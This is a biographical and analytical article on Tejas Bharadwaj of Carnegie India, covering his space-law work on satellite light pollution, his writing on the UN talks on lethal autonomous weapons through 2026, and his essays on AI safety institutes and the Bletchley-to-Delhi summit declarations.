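# Tejas Bharadwaj, Carnegie India analyst of space law, military AI and AI governance

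## Education, early work in space law and role at Carnegie India

Tejas Bharadwaj is an Indian policy analyst, trained as a lawyer, who writes about outer space, military uses of artificial intelligence and international AI governance. He is a senior research analyst in the Technology and Society Program at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington-based think tank. The latest source to list him in that post is a July 2026 copy of his staff page, Carnegie Endowment's *Tejas Bharadwaj*.

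Bharadwaj took a BA LLB with honours in energy law at the School of Law of the University of Petroleum and Energy Studies in Dehradun, in northern India. The staff page and his early papers don't give the years, but he was still a student in 2020, when he submitted a conference abstract on satellites and the night sky. The full paper won that year's Diederiks-Verschoor Award from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), the global association of space lawyers. According to IISL's *Diederiks-Verschoor Award*, the prize goes to the best paper accepted for the institute's colloquium by an author aged 30 or younger with no more than five papers in its proceedings.

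### The dark-skies paper

A satellite constellation is a group of similar satellites that one operator runs for a shared purpose. The best known is Starlink, which the American company SpaceX uses to sell broadband internet. Operators favour low orbits because the shorter distance to the ground reduces signal delay. But the satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright lines on long telescope exposures. A 333-second exposure from the Cerro Tololo observatory in Chile, reproduced in IISL's *Keeping the Night Sky Clear* (2023), shows 19 streaks that astronomers attributed to Starlink. Surveys of wide areas of sky and observations at twilight are especially vulnerable.

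The Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, sets the basic principles for what states may do in space. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and Article II forbids any state to appropriate it. Article VI makes states responsible for authorising and supervising their private companies, so SpaceX's launches legally count as American national activities. Article IX requires states to have due regard for each other's interests and provides for consultation over "harmful interference". The treaty does not mention light pollution, and states have not settled whether reflected light counts as harmful interference. The treaty also has no means of enforcement or of settling disputes, according to *The Dark and Quiet Skies Campaign* (2025), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet.

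In *Protecting the Dark Skies of the Earth from Satellite Constellations*, Bharadwaj (2020) therefore looked mostly to other bodies of law. His longest argument concerns the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and their associated orbits. In the 1970s, its members worried that the spacefaring countries would fill the geostationary orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. They declared that orbit a limited natural resource and reserved positions in it for every country. Lower orbits still go to whoever applies first. Bharadwaj proposed "equitable access" there too, though not by national quotas, since low orbits work differently. The ITU would judge each application on the smallest number of orbital slots the operator needs and on the operator's ability to dim its satellites and limit radio interference. The proposal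 addressed fairness because ground telescopes are many developing countries' main access to space.

This is the paper's boldest proposal and the hardest to carry out. The ITU's procedures exist to prevent radio interference, and Bharadwaj himself doubted that they could deal with light. Reviewing the brightness of satellites would be a new task for the agency, and its member states would have to agree to it.

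He also wanted to adapt a rule from the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference. To stop companies from hoarding frequencies for satellites they never launch, the conference required operators to deploy 10 percent of a constellation within two years of bringing the frequencies into use, half within five and all of it within seven. Bharadwaj saw these stages as a chance to measure the brightness of one batch of satellites and correct the next, as SpaceX had tried to do with darker coatings. He preferred this to a moratorium, which he thought would infringe the freedom to use space under Article I. But the percentages are minimums, so the rule would also need maximums to protect the sky. As it stands, an operator that launches everything in the first year meets every deadline, while one that pauses to redesign its satellites may miss one.

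In the abstract, he expected a slower schedule to do less harm because earlier satellites would have time to move far from the Earth. In the published paper, he instead adopted the finding of an astronomers' workshop that satellites at 600 kilometres or higher are more likely to be the problem, and he asked regulators to cap the altitude.

That request comes from the most practical part of the paper, on national licensing. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had approved Starlink without an environmental review, under an exemption that covers most projects it licenses. Bharadwaj wanted the FCC to examine each constellation's altitude and its brightness at dusk and dawn, and to license only operators able to meet the limits. He argued that such national rules could grow into international ones, citing the 1958 American law that created NASA, which he credited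 with giving impetus to the 1967 treaty.

His last proposal relied on the World Heritage Convention. The night sky cannot be listed because it has no boundaries and lies in no state's territory, but an observatory or a dark-sky reserve might be. The convention obliges its parties to avoid damaging listed sites in other countries, and Bharadwaj inferred that they would have to regulate their satellite operators to prevent such damage. That reading extends the duty considerably, from protecting a place to controlling what passes over it, and the paper cites no case in which a state has accepted it.

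Later events have supported his diagnosis more than his hopes for national law. Astronomers sued the FCC in 2022 over the missing environmental review. In October 2025, Legal Planet still found that no treaty or national law clearly governs satellite brightness.

### Voluntary guidelines and binding law

Between 2020 and 2023, Bharadwaj worked on the same problem in three expert groups. In 2021 he contributed to the Dark and Quiet Skies working group, which brought together the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, the International Astronomical Union and the European Southern Observatory. His staff page does not describe what he contributed.

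The Space Generation Advisory Council (SGAC), an organisation for students and young professionals that supports the UN's work on space, studied how countries were implementing the Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities, 21 recommendations that the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted in 2019. The version of SGAC's *Report on LTS Guidelines National Implementation* presented to the committee's legal subcommittee covers 20 countries on six continents. The team read laws and policies, interviewed experts and graded implementation on three levels, from no known implementation to legislation or substantial practice. Half the countries had rules on limiting debris in their legislation or licensing, and 16 were doing some work on space weather. Few had published anything on precautions for laser beams that pass through space.

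Carnegie's current biography says Bharadwaj co-led SGAC's space sustainability team from 2020 to 2023 and describes him as the author of this report. The report was a group's work, however, and the presentation lists him as one of six researchers under five team leads. He may have become co-leader later.

The guidelines raise the distinction between legally binding and political instruments, which runs through his later writing. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that the states joining it must follow by law. States commit to a political instrument, such as a declaration or set of guidelines, publicly but not in law. Bharadwaj also calls these texts "politically binding". He returned to the choice between the two kinds of instrument when he wrote about autonomous weapons.

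He argued for the political kind in the final report of IISL's working group on light pollution, which he belonged to from 2021 to 2023. Ten authors wrote the report, coordinated by the space lawyer Rafael Moro Aguilar. Bharadwaj was responsible for Section 6, on the UN guidelines, and for a subsection on human rights. He explained that the guidelines do not mention light pollution because states agreed on the final draft in February 2018, before the first large satellite constellations went up in 2019. He suggested extending existing provisions, such as the one on satellite design, or negotiating new ones on reflectivity and altitude.

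The arguments for guidelines over a binding treaty are reasonable, and the history supports them. States had concluded no new space treaty since 1979, and the UN committee decides by consensus. Guidelines let each country act according to its means, which matters to newer space powers that suspect the established ones of using rules to hold them back. They can also serve as a basis for a later treaty, as UN texts of 1961 and 1963 did for the Outer Space Treaty.

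His further claim that it was "only a matter of time" before the guidelines became binding custom is much weaker. Customary international law depends on states following a practice consistently and believing that the law requires it. Bharadwaj named both conditions but offered evidence only for the practice. States expressly adopted these guidelines as voluntary, so a government may follow them simply because it thinks they are sensible. Judging by the SGAC study he had worked on, the practice was also less consistent than he acknowledged.

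In the subsection on human rights, he proposed a binding protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects participation in cultural life and the freedom of scientific research. The protocol would declare astronomy, including ordinary stargazing, a cultural right. He thought this was more likely than an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty. But he warned that without the support of the active spacefaring countries, it would fail like the 1979 Moon Agreement, which he described as a failure because too few countries had ratified it.

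Section 6 ends by noting that the UN working group on the guidelines was already overburdened and that most members of the committee preferred a separate expert group on dark skies. The committee works by consensus, so it can block a guideline as easily as a treaty. In June 2023 it failed to agree on keeping the subject on its scientific subcommittee's agenda.

### Carnegie India and two early articles

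Carnegie India was founded in 2016 and runs programs on political economy, security studies, and technology and society. Bharadwaj works in the technology and society program, which covers data governance, semiconductors and defence, AI and biosafety, digital public infrastructure, and India's technology partnerships with other governments. He also helps convene the centre's annual conference, the Global Technology Summit, which Carnegie India organises jointly with India's Ministry of External Affairs. He therefore works alongside the ministry that conducts the diplomacy he writes about. Readers may want to keep that in mind when reading his assessments of Indian policy, though Carnegie takes no institutional positions and its authors publish their own views.

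His early writing for the centre weighs rules against India's commercial and diplomatic interests. In autumn 2022, he and Konark Bhandari wrote an opinion article for ThePrint, *Indian space tech should now build small satellites, forge big global partnerships*, as part of a series tied to that year's summit. India's space agency, ISRO, had just launched 36 satellites for OneWeb after the company's Russian launch partner withdrew. Bhandari and Bharadwaj argued that India should go further and offer smaller countries a complete service that included building and launching satellites, providing access and teaching the skills. The uses would range from defence to farming and disaster management. With ISRO's new small rocket, for payloads under 500 kilograms, customers would not have to wait for room on a larger one.

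The economic argument was looser and included no figures. The two authors suggested that cheaper spectrum might bring more users of satellite broadband in India, that more users might lower the cost of each terminal, and that ISRO might then subsidise adoption in other countries. They acknowledged that India had a reputation for delays in its projects abroad. They called orbital congestion a "valid fear" and pointed to India's chairmanship of the UN working group on the sustainability guidelines. They did not discuss the brightness of satellites, the subject of Bharadwaj's prize paper.

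He returned to that subject in September 2023 with an essay in an anthology by the centre's younger scholars, Priyadarshini, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Carnegie India's Emerging Voices 2023*. He weighed the harm to telescope observations against internet access for remote areas and a satellite industry that the Indian government wanted to grow. One study had put the extra cost of mitigation for the Vera C. Rubin telescope in Chile at nearly $22 million. India had told the UN committee that light from constellations had forced a reset of its space observatory AstroSat. It was also building telescopes to track objects in orbit, which need dark skies too.

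By his account, India supported both the UN agenda item and the expert group, while Russia objected to a separate item. He advised continuing to work at the UN while building agreement elsewhere. He suggested a workshop for Indian astronomers and satellite companies, followed by talks that include both officials and outside experts, and discussion in the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia). The BRICS countries' astronomy group could be a way to reach Russia.

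He later became more cautious about national law. In 2020 he wanted regulators to make licences depend on an operator's ability to limit brightness. Now he warned that any additional rules could keep companies out of India's young market, and he hoped American regulation would prevent "restrictive international norms". This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same essay that US regulation alone will not be enough. He wanted norms that states could agree on without slowing the industry, but the essay does not say what those norms would require of an operator.

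### Titles, subjects and co-authors

No public page gives the date Bharadwaj joined Carnegie India, but he was there by autumn 2022, when ThePrint identified him as a research assistant. An undated Carnegie India list of experts, saved in November 2025, describes him as a research analyst, and his staff page, saved in January 2026, describes him as a senior research analyst. Either page may have been out of date when it was saved, so these copies do not establish when he was promoted to either role.

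The same caution applies to the changing descriptions of his subjects. An earlier version of Carnegie Endowment's *Tejas Bharadwaj*, which appears to have the oldest wording, lists space law, military applications of AI and autonomy, and U.S.-India export controls. The January 2026 copy of Carnegie India's *Tejas Bharadwaj* replaces export controls with defence technology and cybersecurity. By March 2026, a fuller text in Carnegie India's *Tejas Bharadwaj* specified lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and engage targets without human intervention. All three versions list space law first and include military AI, so the change is in the other subjects.

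Bharadwaj did much of that work jointly with others. Bhandari was an associate fellow when the two wrote for ThePrint and is listed as a fellow in the technology program on the later list of experts. The same list includes Amlan Mohanty, a nonresident research fellow in the program whose subjects include AI. Charukeshi Bhatt and Nidhi Singh, who co-wrote some of Bharadwaj's later work, are also colleagues from Carnegie India.

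## Autonomous weapons and India's position at the United Nations

Bharadwaj had considered the choice between guidelines and treaties in space law, and in 2024 he took up the same choice for autonomous weapons. That year he and his colleague Charukeshi Bhatt published two texts on the UN talks and India's part in them. The first mainly reports India's position, while the second compares it with those of other states and suggests why India holds it.

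A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) engages targets without human intervention, so a drone that flies itself but waits for an operator to approve each strike is not one. States agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how they may fight wars and protects civilians, applies to LAWS, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

Most of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty whose five protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Article 8 lets the parties add more protocols. Informal meetings on LAWS followed a 2013 mandate, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Observer states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend, but only the parties make decisions. They decide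 by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, while the group was developing the eleven guiding principles it released in 2019. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that people remain responsible for their use.

### India's reasons, as reported in February 2024

The earlier text, *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, came out on 26 February 2024 in a series drawn from that season's Global Technology Summit. Two months before, the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution asking the secretary-general to collect states' views on LAWS and report back. India voted against it. In the paper, Bharadwaj and Bhatt explained the thinking behind that vote and India's wider opposition to a treaty.

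India considers the GGE the right place for talks on autonomous weapons because the group already brings the relevant parties together and has years of work to build on. In March 2023, for example, its chair compiled the definitions that states had proposed. India argues that a separate process at the General Assembly would duplicate this work.

India also holds that IHL is technology-neutral, meaning that a weapon's legality depends on its effects rather than the technology it uses. For example, armies may use lasers, but Protocol IV of the CCW forbids laser weapons designed to blind. On this view, existing law already covers LAWS, and there is less need for a new approach outside IHL because states have affirmed that human operators are responsible for these weapons.

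The laser example supports only half of this argument. Protocol IV targets an effect, but it is also a binding rule that states wrote for one kind of weapon, which suggests they did not think the general principles were enough. A protocol on LAWS could similarly prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can foresee or limit, without restricting autonomy itself.

India's next reason is that a treaty is premature while states are still working out what LAWS are. It cites the Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism, which India proposed at the UN in 1996 and which states have never adopted. Bharadwaj and Bhatt attribute this simply to the lack of an agreed definition of international terrorism. The case does show how long such a dispute can last, but negotiators often settle definitions while they draft a treaty, so the lack of a definition is not always a reason to delay negotiations.

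Finally, India objects to blanket condemnation, which it fears would stigmatise useful technology. It expects autonomy to make weapons more precise and to reduce human error. The essay links this to a finding by the UN's disarmament research institute that militaries also use AI for tasks such as logistics and data processing. But a treaty on lethal weapons would not have to cover logistics software. The essay gives no evidence on the harder question of whether autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians.

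In place of a treaty, India supported a political declaration based on the 2019 principles, which governments would then carry out through national policies.

Bharadwaj and Bhatt mostly attribute the arguments to India until the closing paragraph, where they themselves call its choice of the GGE "convincing" because it avoids having multiple forums, builds on earlier work and takes account of the benefits of military AI. They endorse the choice of forum, but not every reason India gives against a treaty. They also leave unanswered an objection from earlier in the essay, where the campaign groups Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 say that some states developing these weapons use the consensus rule to hold up binding law. If the groups are right, the GGE's work has gone on this long partly because those states delayed it.

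### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The longer article, published on 30 August 2024, examines why the talks were so slow. Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that states were not describing the same thing:

- Eleven states, most of them Latin American, proposed in 2021 to cover any weapon that identifies and engages targets in response to triggers in its environment, without human intervention.
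- France set a higher bar and required a weapon that can modify its own programming and set its own objectives.
- China, in 2018, described weapons with complete autonomy that nobody can stop after launch.
- Russia, in 2022, described LAWS as future weapons that do not yet exist on the battlefield.

A treaty's effect would depend mostly on how it defines autonomous weapons. The broad definition could cover weapons that armies already have. A ban based on the Chinese or French definition might require its supporters to give up nothing, since few militaries would want a weapon they cannot recall or one that picks its own goals. Bhatt and Bharadwaj cite experts who warn that such futuristic definitions draw attention away from the legal problems of existing systems.

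One of their own examples shows how easily the term "autonomous weapon" can be applied too broadly. They include Gospel, used by Israel, among the systems suggesting that weapons with some autonomous capabilities may already be in use. But a commentary in The Sunday Guardian's *New arms race* describes Gospel as software that sifts surveillance data and lists buildings to strike. It recommends targets but does not engage them, though it still raises serious questions about human judgement.

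States also disagreed about how to regulate LAWS. In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European countries proposed a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and require all others to comply with it. Many states had moved towards this approach by 2023, perhaps because it would require little change from them. Using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful, so the prohibition would add something only if states agreed on which weapons it covers.

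Beyond that common ground, 14 states, again mostly Latin American, submitted a draft protocol in 2023, and Pakistan also wanted one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and others preferred to build on existing IHL. Türkiye favoured political guidelines. Russia saw no convincing reason for limits. China doubted that existing law was sufficient and was open to discussing further protocols, so its position differed somewhat from India's.

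### The vote of December 2023

Governments frustrated with the GGE had taken the subject to other forums. Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent treaty talks in the Belén Communiqué of 2023, and Caribbean and West African groups made similar appeals in 2023 and 2024. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a treaty by 2026. Austria introduced the General Assembly resolution in October 2023 with more than 40 co-sponsors, and held its own conference in Vienna the following April.

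Bhatt and Bharadwaj give the final vote on the resolution as 152 in favour and five against, with eleven abstentions. The figure of five may come from the earlier vote in the assembly's First Committee, since the plenary appears to have recorded only four against. India voted against the resolution both times.

They infer three factors that "could have driven" India's vote, though India has not officially given these as its reasons. First, the GGE brings together military, legal and technical specialists, while the assembly includes all 193 UN members. The CCW has also produced binding protocols, whereas assembly resolutions are often non-binding. Second, building on the GGE's existing work could save time if states wanted an instrument by 2026. Third, Australia, China, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States all regard the GGE as the proper forum, and rules made without them might have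 little effect.

These are good reasons to keep the GGE but weaker reasons to vote against this resolution, which asked for a report and put LAWS on the next session's agenda without closing the GGE or starting treaty talks. The United States shared India's preference for the GGE and its worry about fragmentation, yet voted in favour. India also sent in its views for the secretary-general's report, which drew 91 submissions. Preference for the GGE therefore cannot fully explain India's vote, and the most likely additional reason is concern about where a process decided by majority vote might lead.

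Military interest partly explains India's position, as Bhatt and Bharadwaj acknowledge. They call autonomous weapons a crucial priority for India, with uses along remote borders and where an enemy has cut communications. But most of their examples are other kinds of systems. They name one that dispenses countermeasures, one that tows artillery, and an uncrewed MQ-9B SeaGuardian aircraft that India sent to assess and respond to a hijacking in the Arabian Sea. India could keep all of these under a treaty limited to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

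### A declaration first, a treaty later

The most original proposal in the August article is that states first adopt a political declaration within the GGE, based on the eleven principles, and consider a treaty afterwards. A binding treaty secures better compliance from the states that join, but unclear definitions and strict duties may keep others out. If the countries with the most advanced weapons stay away, the loss in participation may outweigh the gain in compliance. A declaration would let those countries commit to something now. It might also restore confidence in the GGE and lead to a new CCW protocol.

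Their precedent is the familiar one from space law, the 1963 declaration that the UN space committee drafted ahead of the Outer Space Treaty.

This shows that the sequence can work, but it is an easier case than LAWS. The declaration became a treaty in four years, whereas the GGE's principles were already five years old when Bhatt and Bharadwaj wrote, and states had not turned them into a declaration or a protocol. The 2019 sustainability guidelines, from Bharadwaj's own field, are a less encouraging example because they remain voluntary. The General Assembly adopted the 1963 declaration, so the precedent suggests that a specialist committee and the assembly can work on the same subject together, which is close to what Austria wanted and India opposed.

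Two political instruments on military AI already existed. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, which ended with a call to action on topics such as national strategies and sharing good practice. At the same summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, with ten measures for governments to apply at home. By March 2024, 54 countries had endorsed the declaration. Both instruments cover far more than weapons and are based on the assumption that armies will use AI.

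India endorsed neither the REAIM call nor the American declaration. In February, Bharadwaj and Bhatt had written that the American declaration reflected a view like India's, which makes India's absence harder to understand. The August article records the absence without a specific explanation. India may have wanted a declaration only inside the CCW, where it could help write the text and block what it disliked. Other countries' choices also suggest that voluntary texts do not attract everyone. China endorsed the REAIM call but not the American declaration, Israel did the reverse, and Russia endorsed neither.

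### Other proposals from India

Several Indian writers start from the same security problem and reach different conclusions. The closest to Bharadwaj and Bhatt is *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a commentary from the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a defence think tank in New Delhi. It cites their February essay and also recommends a political declaration based on the eleven principles, but it is blunter than they are about India's motive. India's neighbours Pakistan and China have nuclear weapons, and China is investing in what it calls "intelligentised" warfare. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it saw the terms as discriminatory, and it does not want a treaty on LAWS that favours countries with better technology. The commentary also warns that if the GGE failed, the General Assembly might vote for a prohibition, leaving India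 outside the talks that set the rules.

The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, proposed more detailed rules in November 2025. Its paper, *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, argues that definitions based on full autonomy let states escape regulation by keeping a person at the final step. It recommends that India define LAWS by their ability to perform a range of functions autonomously and make human control a condition of their use. Weapons that can loiter over an area for long periods would not be allowed to engage targets autonomously, and LAWS would be barred from nuclear forces. Once states had widely adopted such norms, India would push for a binding treaty. Bhatt and Bharadwaj proposed the same order of steps, but did not specify in their article what the early norms should contain.

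Pooja Arora, a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University, took the opposite side in The Sunday Guardian. She wanted India to lead an urgent effort to create binding rules and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States would report their autonomous weapons to the agency, which would review them and investigate violations. She saw China as the reason for a treaty, because without one India would face a Chinese arsenal it had no way of examining. She also feared that machines on both sides of a border could escalate a clash faster than leaders could stop it.

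Her argument depends on inspection, but the Takshashila paper notes that methods of verifying limits on AI remain untested and that civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may be all it takes to let a drone attack without human permission. This weakens the case for relying on a treaty to reveal what China has, though it is less of an objection to agreeing on what is lawful.

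### The GGE's report and the review conference of 2026

The events of 2026 tested both sides' claims about consensus. Since 2023 the GGE had had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, prepared a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later the number was above 70.

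The draft included the definition that states had lacked. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. This definition is much closer to the broad proposal of 2021 than to the French, Chinese or Russian descriptions. The ICRC (2026) called the definition in the July 2026 draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

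The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the next week that the agreed elements include a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The American delegate said that a characterisation had "long eluded us".

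This was a success for Bharadwaj and Bhatt, who had argued that the GGE could find common ground among the major military powers. Russia, China, the United States and India all accepted the text. But Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and Switzerland and Panama regretted the loss of elements they thought important. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to begin negotiations.

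The report also removed much of the basis for arguing that a treaty was premature because there was no definition, but India still considered a treaty premature. Its ambassador called the elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and wanted the review conference to endorse them. But he asked for time to "continue deliberations" and for a place where states could compare how they apply the principles at home. He now stressed that the technology was evolving rapidly. That is a reason to write rules that states can revise, but it could justify waiting indefinitely, because the technology will keep changing.

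Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on policy issues, lists India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations", according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). India's statement at the preparatory meeting was more guarded than that label suggests, as it neither requested negotiations nor explicitly rejected them.

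The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's newsletter, published by Lex International, favours a treaty, but his account of the drafting is detailed. During the last night, the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" and then just an instrument. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Under the final text, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided.

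The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". In AFP's report, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said the work should take two years and establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. Neither account mentions India's part in the final bargaining.

The critics were right about consensus, which let a few states with advanced weapons turn a majority's request for a treaty into something much weaker. But all 128 parties remain in the process, which is what Bharadwaj and Bhatt valued about it. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. They could probably move faster there, but they would still face the problem Bharadwaj and Bhatt raised in 2024, because nothing in the November talks suggests that Russia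 or the United States would join.

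## From AI safety institutes to the New Delhi summit

While Bharadwaj was writing about the slow talks on weapons, governments were setting up public bodies to test civilian AI. An AI safety institute is usually a state-backed body that studies the risks of AI, tests models and advises policymakers. The idea came out of the first AI summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused on frontier models, general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Companies had normally just briefed officials on the risks of such models, but those taking part in the summit agreed to independent testing.

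Bharadwaj wrote about AI safety institutes twice, in June 2024 and April 2026. In the first piece, he and his colleague Amlan Mohanty wanted India to consider setting up its own. By the second, the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and India had hosted a summit whose declaration did not use the word.

### The case for an Indian institute

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) explained that governments had given similar tasks to quite different bodies. The British institute had already tested five models but had no regulatory powers, so it relied on companies to cooperate. The American one belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. Singapore gave the job to the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The EU's AI Office served as its safety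 institute and could also use legal powers under the AI Act.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network to share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor harms together. Mohanty and Bharadwaj thought the network's success would depend largely on whether such different institutes could produce compatible methods.

They argued for an Indian institute on domestic and diplomatic grounds. Safety was already a pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and an institute could bring expertise to the Indian tools under development. They expected companies to support it because domestic testing capacity might help prevent burdensome regulation and make Indian checks compatible with those in foreign markets. India had also joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement,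 and they argued that an institute would keep it involved in international discussions.

The diplomatic reason was the more convincing one. India had not signed the statement behind the new network, and a country without an institute would have had little to offer a group that existed to share test results. But the essay recommends only that the government convene a "strategic dialogue" on the need for an institute. It does not recommend where to house one or what budget and legal powers to give it, although its comparison shows how much these choices matter.

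The prediction about companies was less certain. Three months later, Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, reported in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that some in industry feared "yet another bureaucracy". Others asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted one. He also described a more favourable group, which hoped that an Indian institute could connect richer and poorer countries and give the government testing skills it lacked.

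Chaudhuri answered the sceptics by proposing to keep the institute out of regulation and perhaps call it something else. He imagined a hub at a leading technology university or a centre for social-impact projects, where engineers from Kenya and Nauru might work with Germans and Americans. It would offer cheap computing power and adapt open-source language models for farming, water or health. This might have won over companies, but it is mostly a plan for spreading AI. He wanted the hub to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but said little about who would test models or what would happen if one failed.

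### What India set up

Secondary accounts disagree about when the Indian institute began. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, dates its launch to March 2024. That is hard to believe, because Mohanty and Bharadwaj were still asking for a discussion of the idea that June, and *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) still described it as a plan in October.

Government sources support a later date. On 20 December 2024, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted companies, academics and civil society on the institute's scope and operating model. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute on 30 January 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), it would take a "techno-legal approach", which broadly means building legal principles into the technology. The next day, IndiaAI's *India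 Takes the Lead* (2025) said that the institute "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model, with universities, research bodies and companies taking on projects.

It is less clear when the institute started work. On 15 February 2026, a day before the New Delhi summit opened, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still listed it among the new institutions the guidelines recommended establishing. A month later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working with universities, startups and industry. Both could be true if the institute is mainly a network of research projects and not yet a separate organisation.

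The projects announced alongside it include work at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which removes the effect of harmful or incorrect training data from a model without full retraining. The arrangement is therefore closer to Singapore's university centre than to a government testing laboratory, and it is consistent with Chaudhuri's preference for working through existing institutions. The announcements do not include his idea of a hub for visiting engineers.

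### Counting "safety" in four declarations

Bharadwaj returned to the subject on 30 April 2026 with *The AI Safety Journey From Bletchley to Delhi*. He wrote it alone as a chapter of a Carnegie India collection on the New Delhi summit, *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues. He argues that discussion of existential threats "gradually matured" into an effort to make AI secure, reliable and worthy of public trust.

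His main evidence is a table of references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations and the number of endorsements each declaration received. The table below compares his figures with the official texts and lists. IFAD is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

| Summit | Bharadwaj's count | "Safe" or "safety" in the body | Exact phrase "AI safety" | Endorsements in his table | Endorsements in the official list |
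|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 28 countries, EU | 28 countries, EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 9 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92 countries, EU, IFAD | 90 countries, EU, IFAD |

The essay's mistakes are small. For Paris, it gives 57 states in the text and 58 in the table. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) shows that the table is right. In the text on Seoul, Bharadwaj leaves out South Korea, the co-host, which may be why the table gives a total of nine countries but lists ten. For New Delhi, he seems to have counted the EU and IFAD twice, since the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, including both. New Zealand also joined the Bletchley commitment in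 October 2024, after the summit.

Bharadwaj's column of word counts is headed "AI Safety", but the figure of 15 for Bletchley includes every "safe" and "safety" in the text, and the figure of 14 for Seoul requires also counting the title and the word "safeguards". The exact phrase "AI safety" appears more often in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) than in the much longer Bletchley text. The counts therefore don't show that interest in safety was already falling by Seoul.

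The drop after Seoul is real, and the Paris figure may understate it, because both uses of "AI safety" in the Paris statement come in a sentence praising the earlier summits. The change at New Delhi went beyond that term, as the declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "harm" either. By contrast, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of failures to keep AI under human control.

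### From "safety" to "secure and trusted"

Bharadwaj links the new vocabulary to changes in the institutes. Days after the Paris summit of February 2025, the United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remained within NIST. He says such institutes now seek voluntary commitments from companies, help set international standards, and test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

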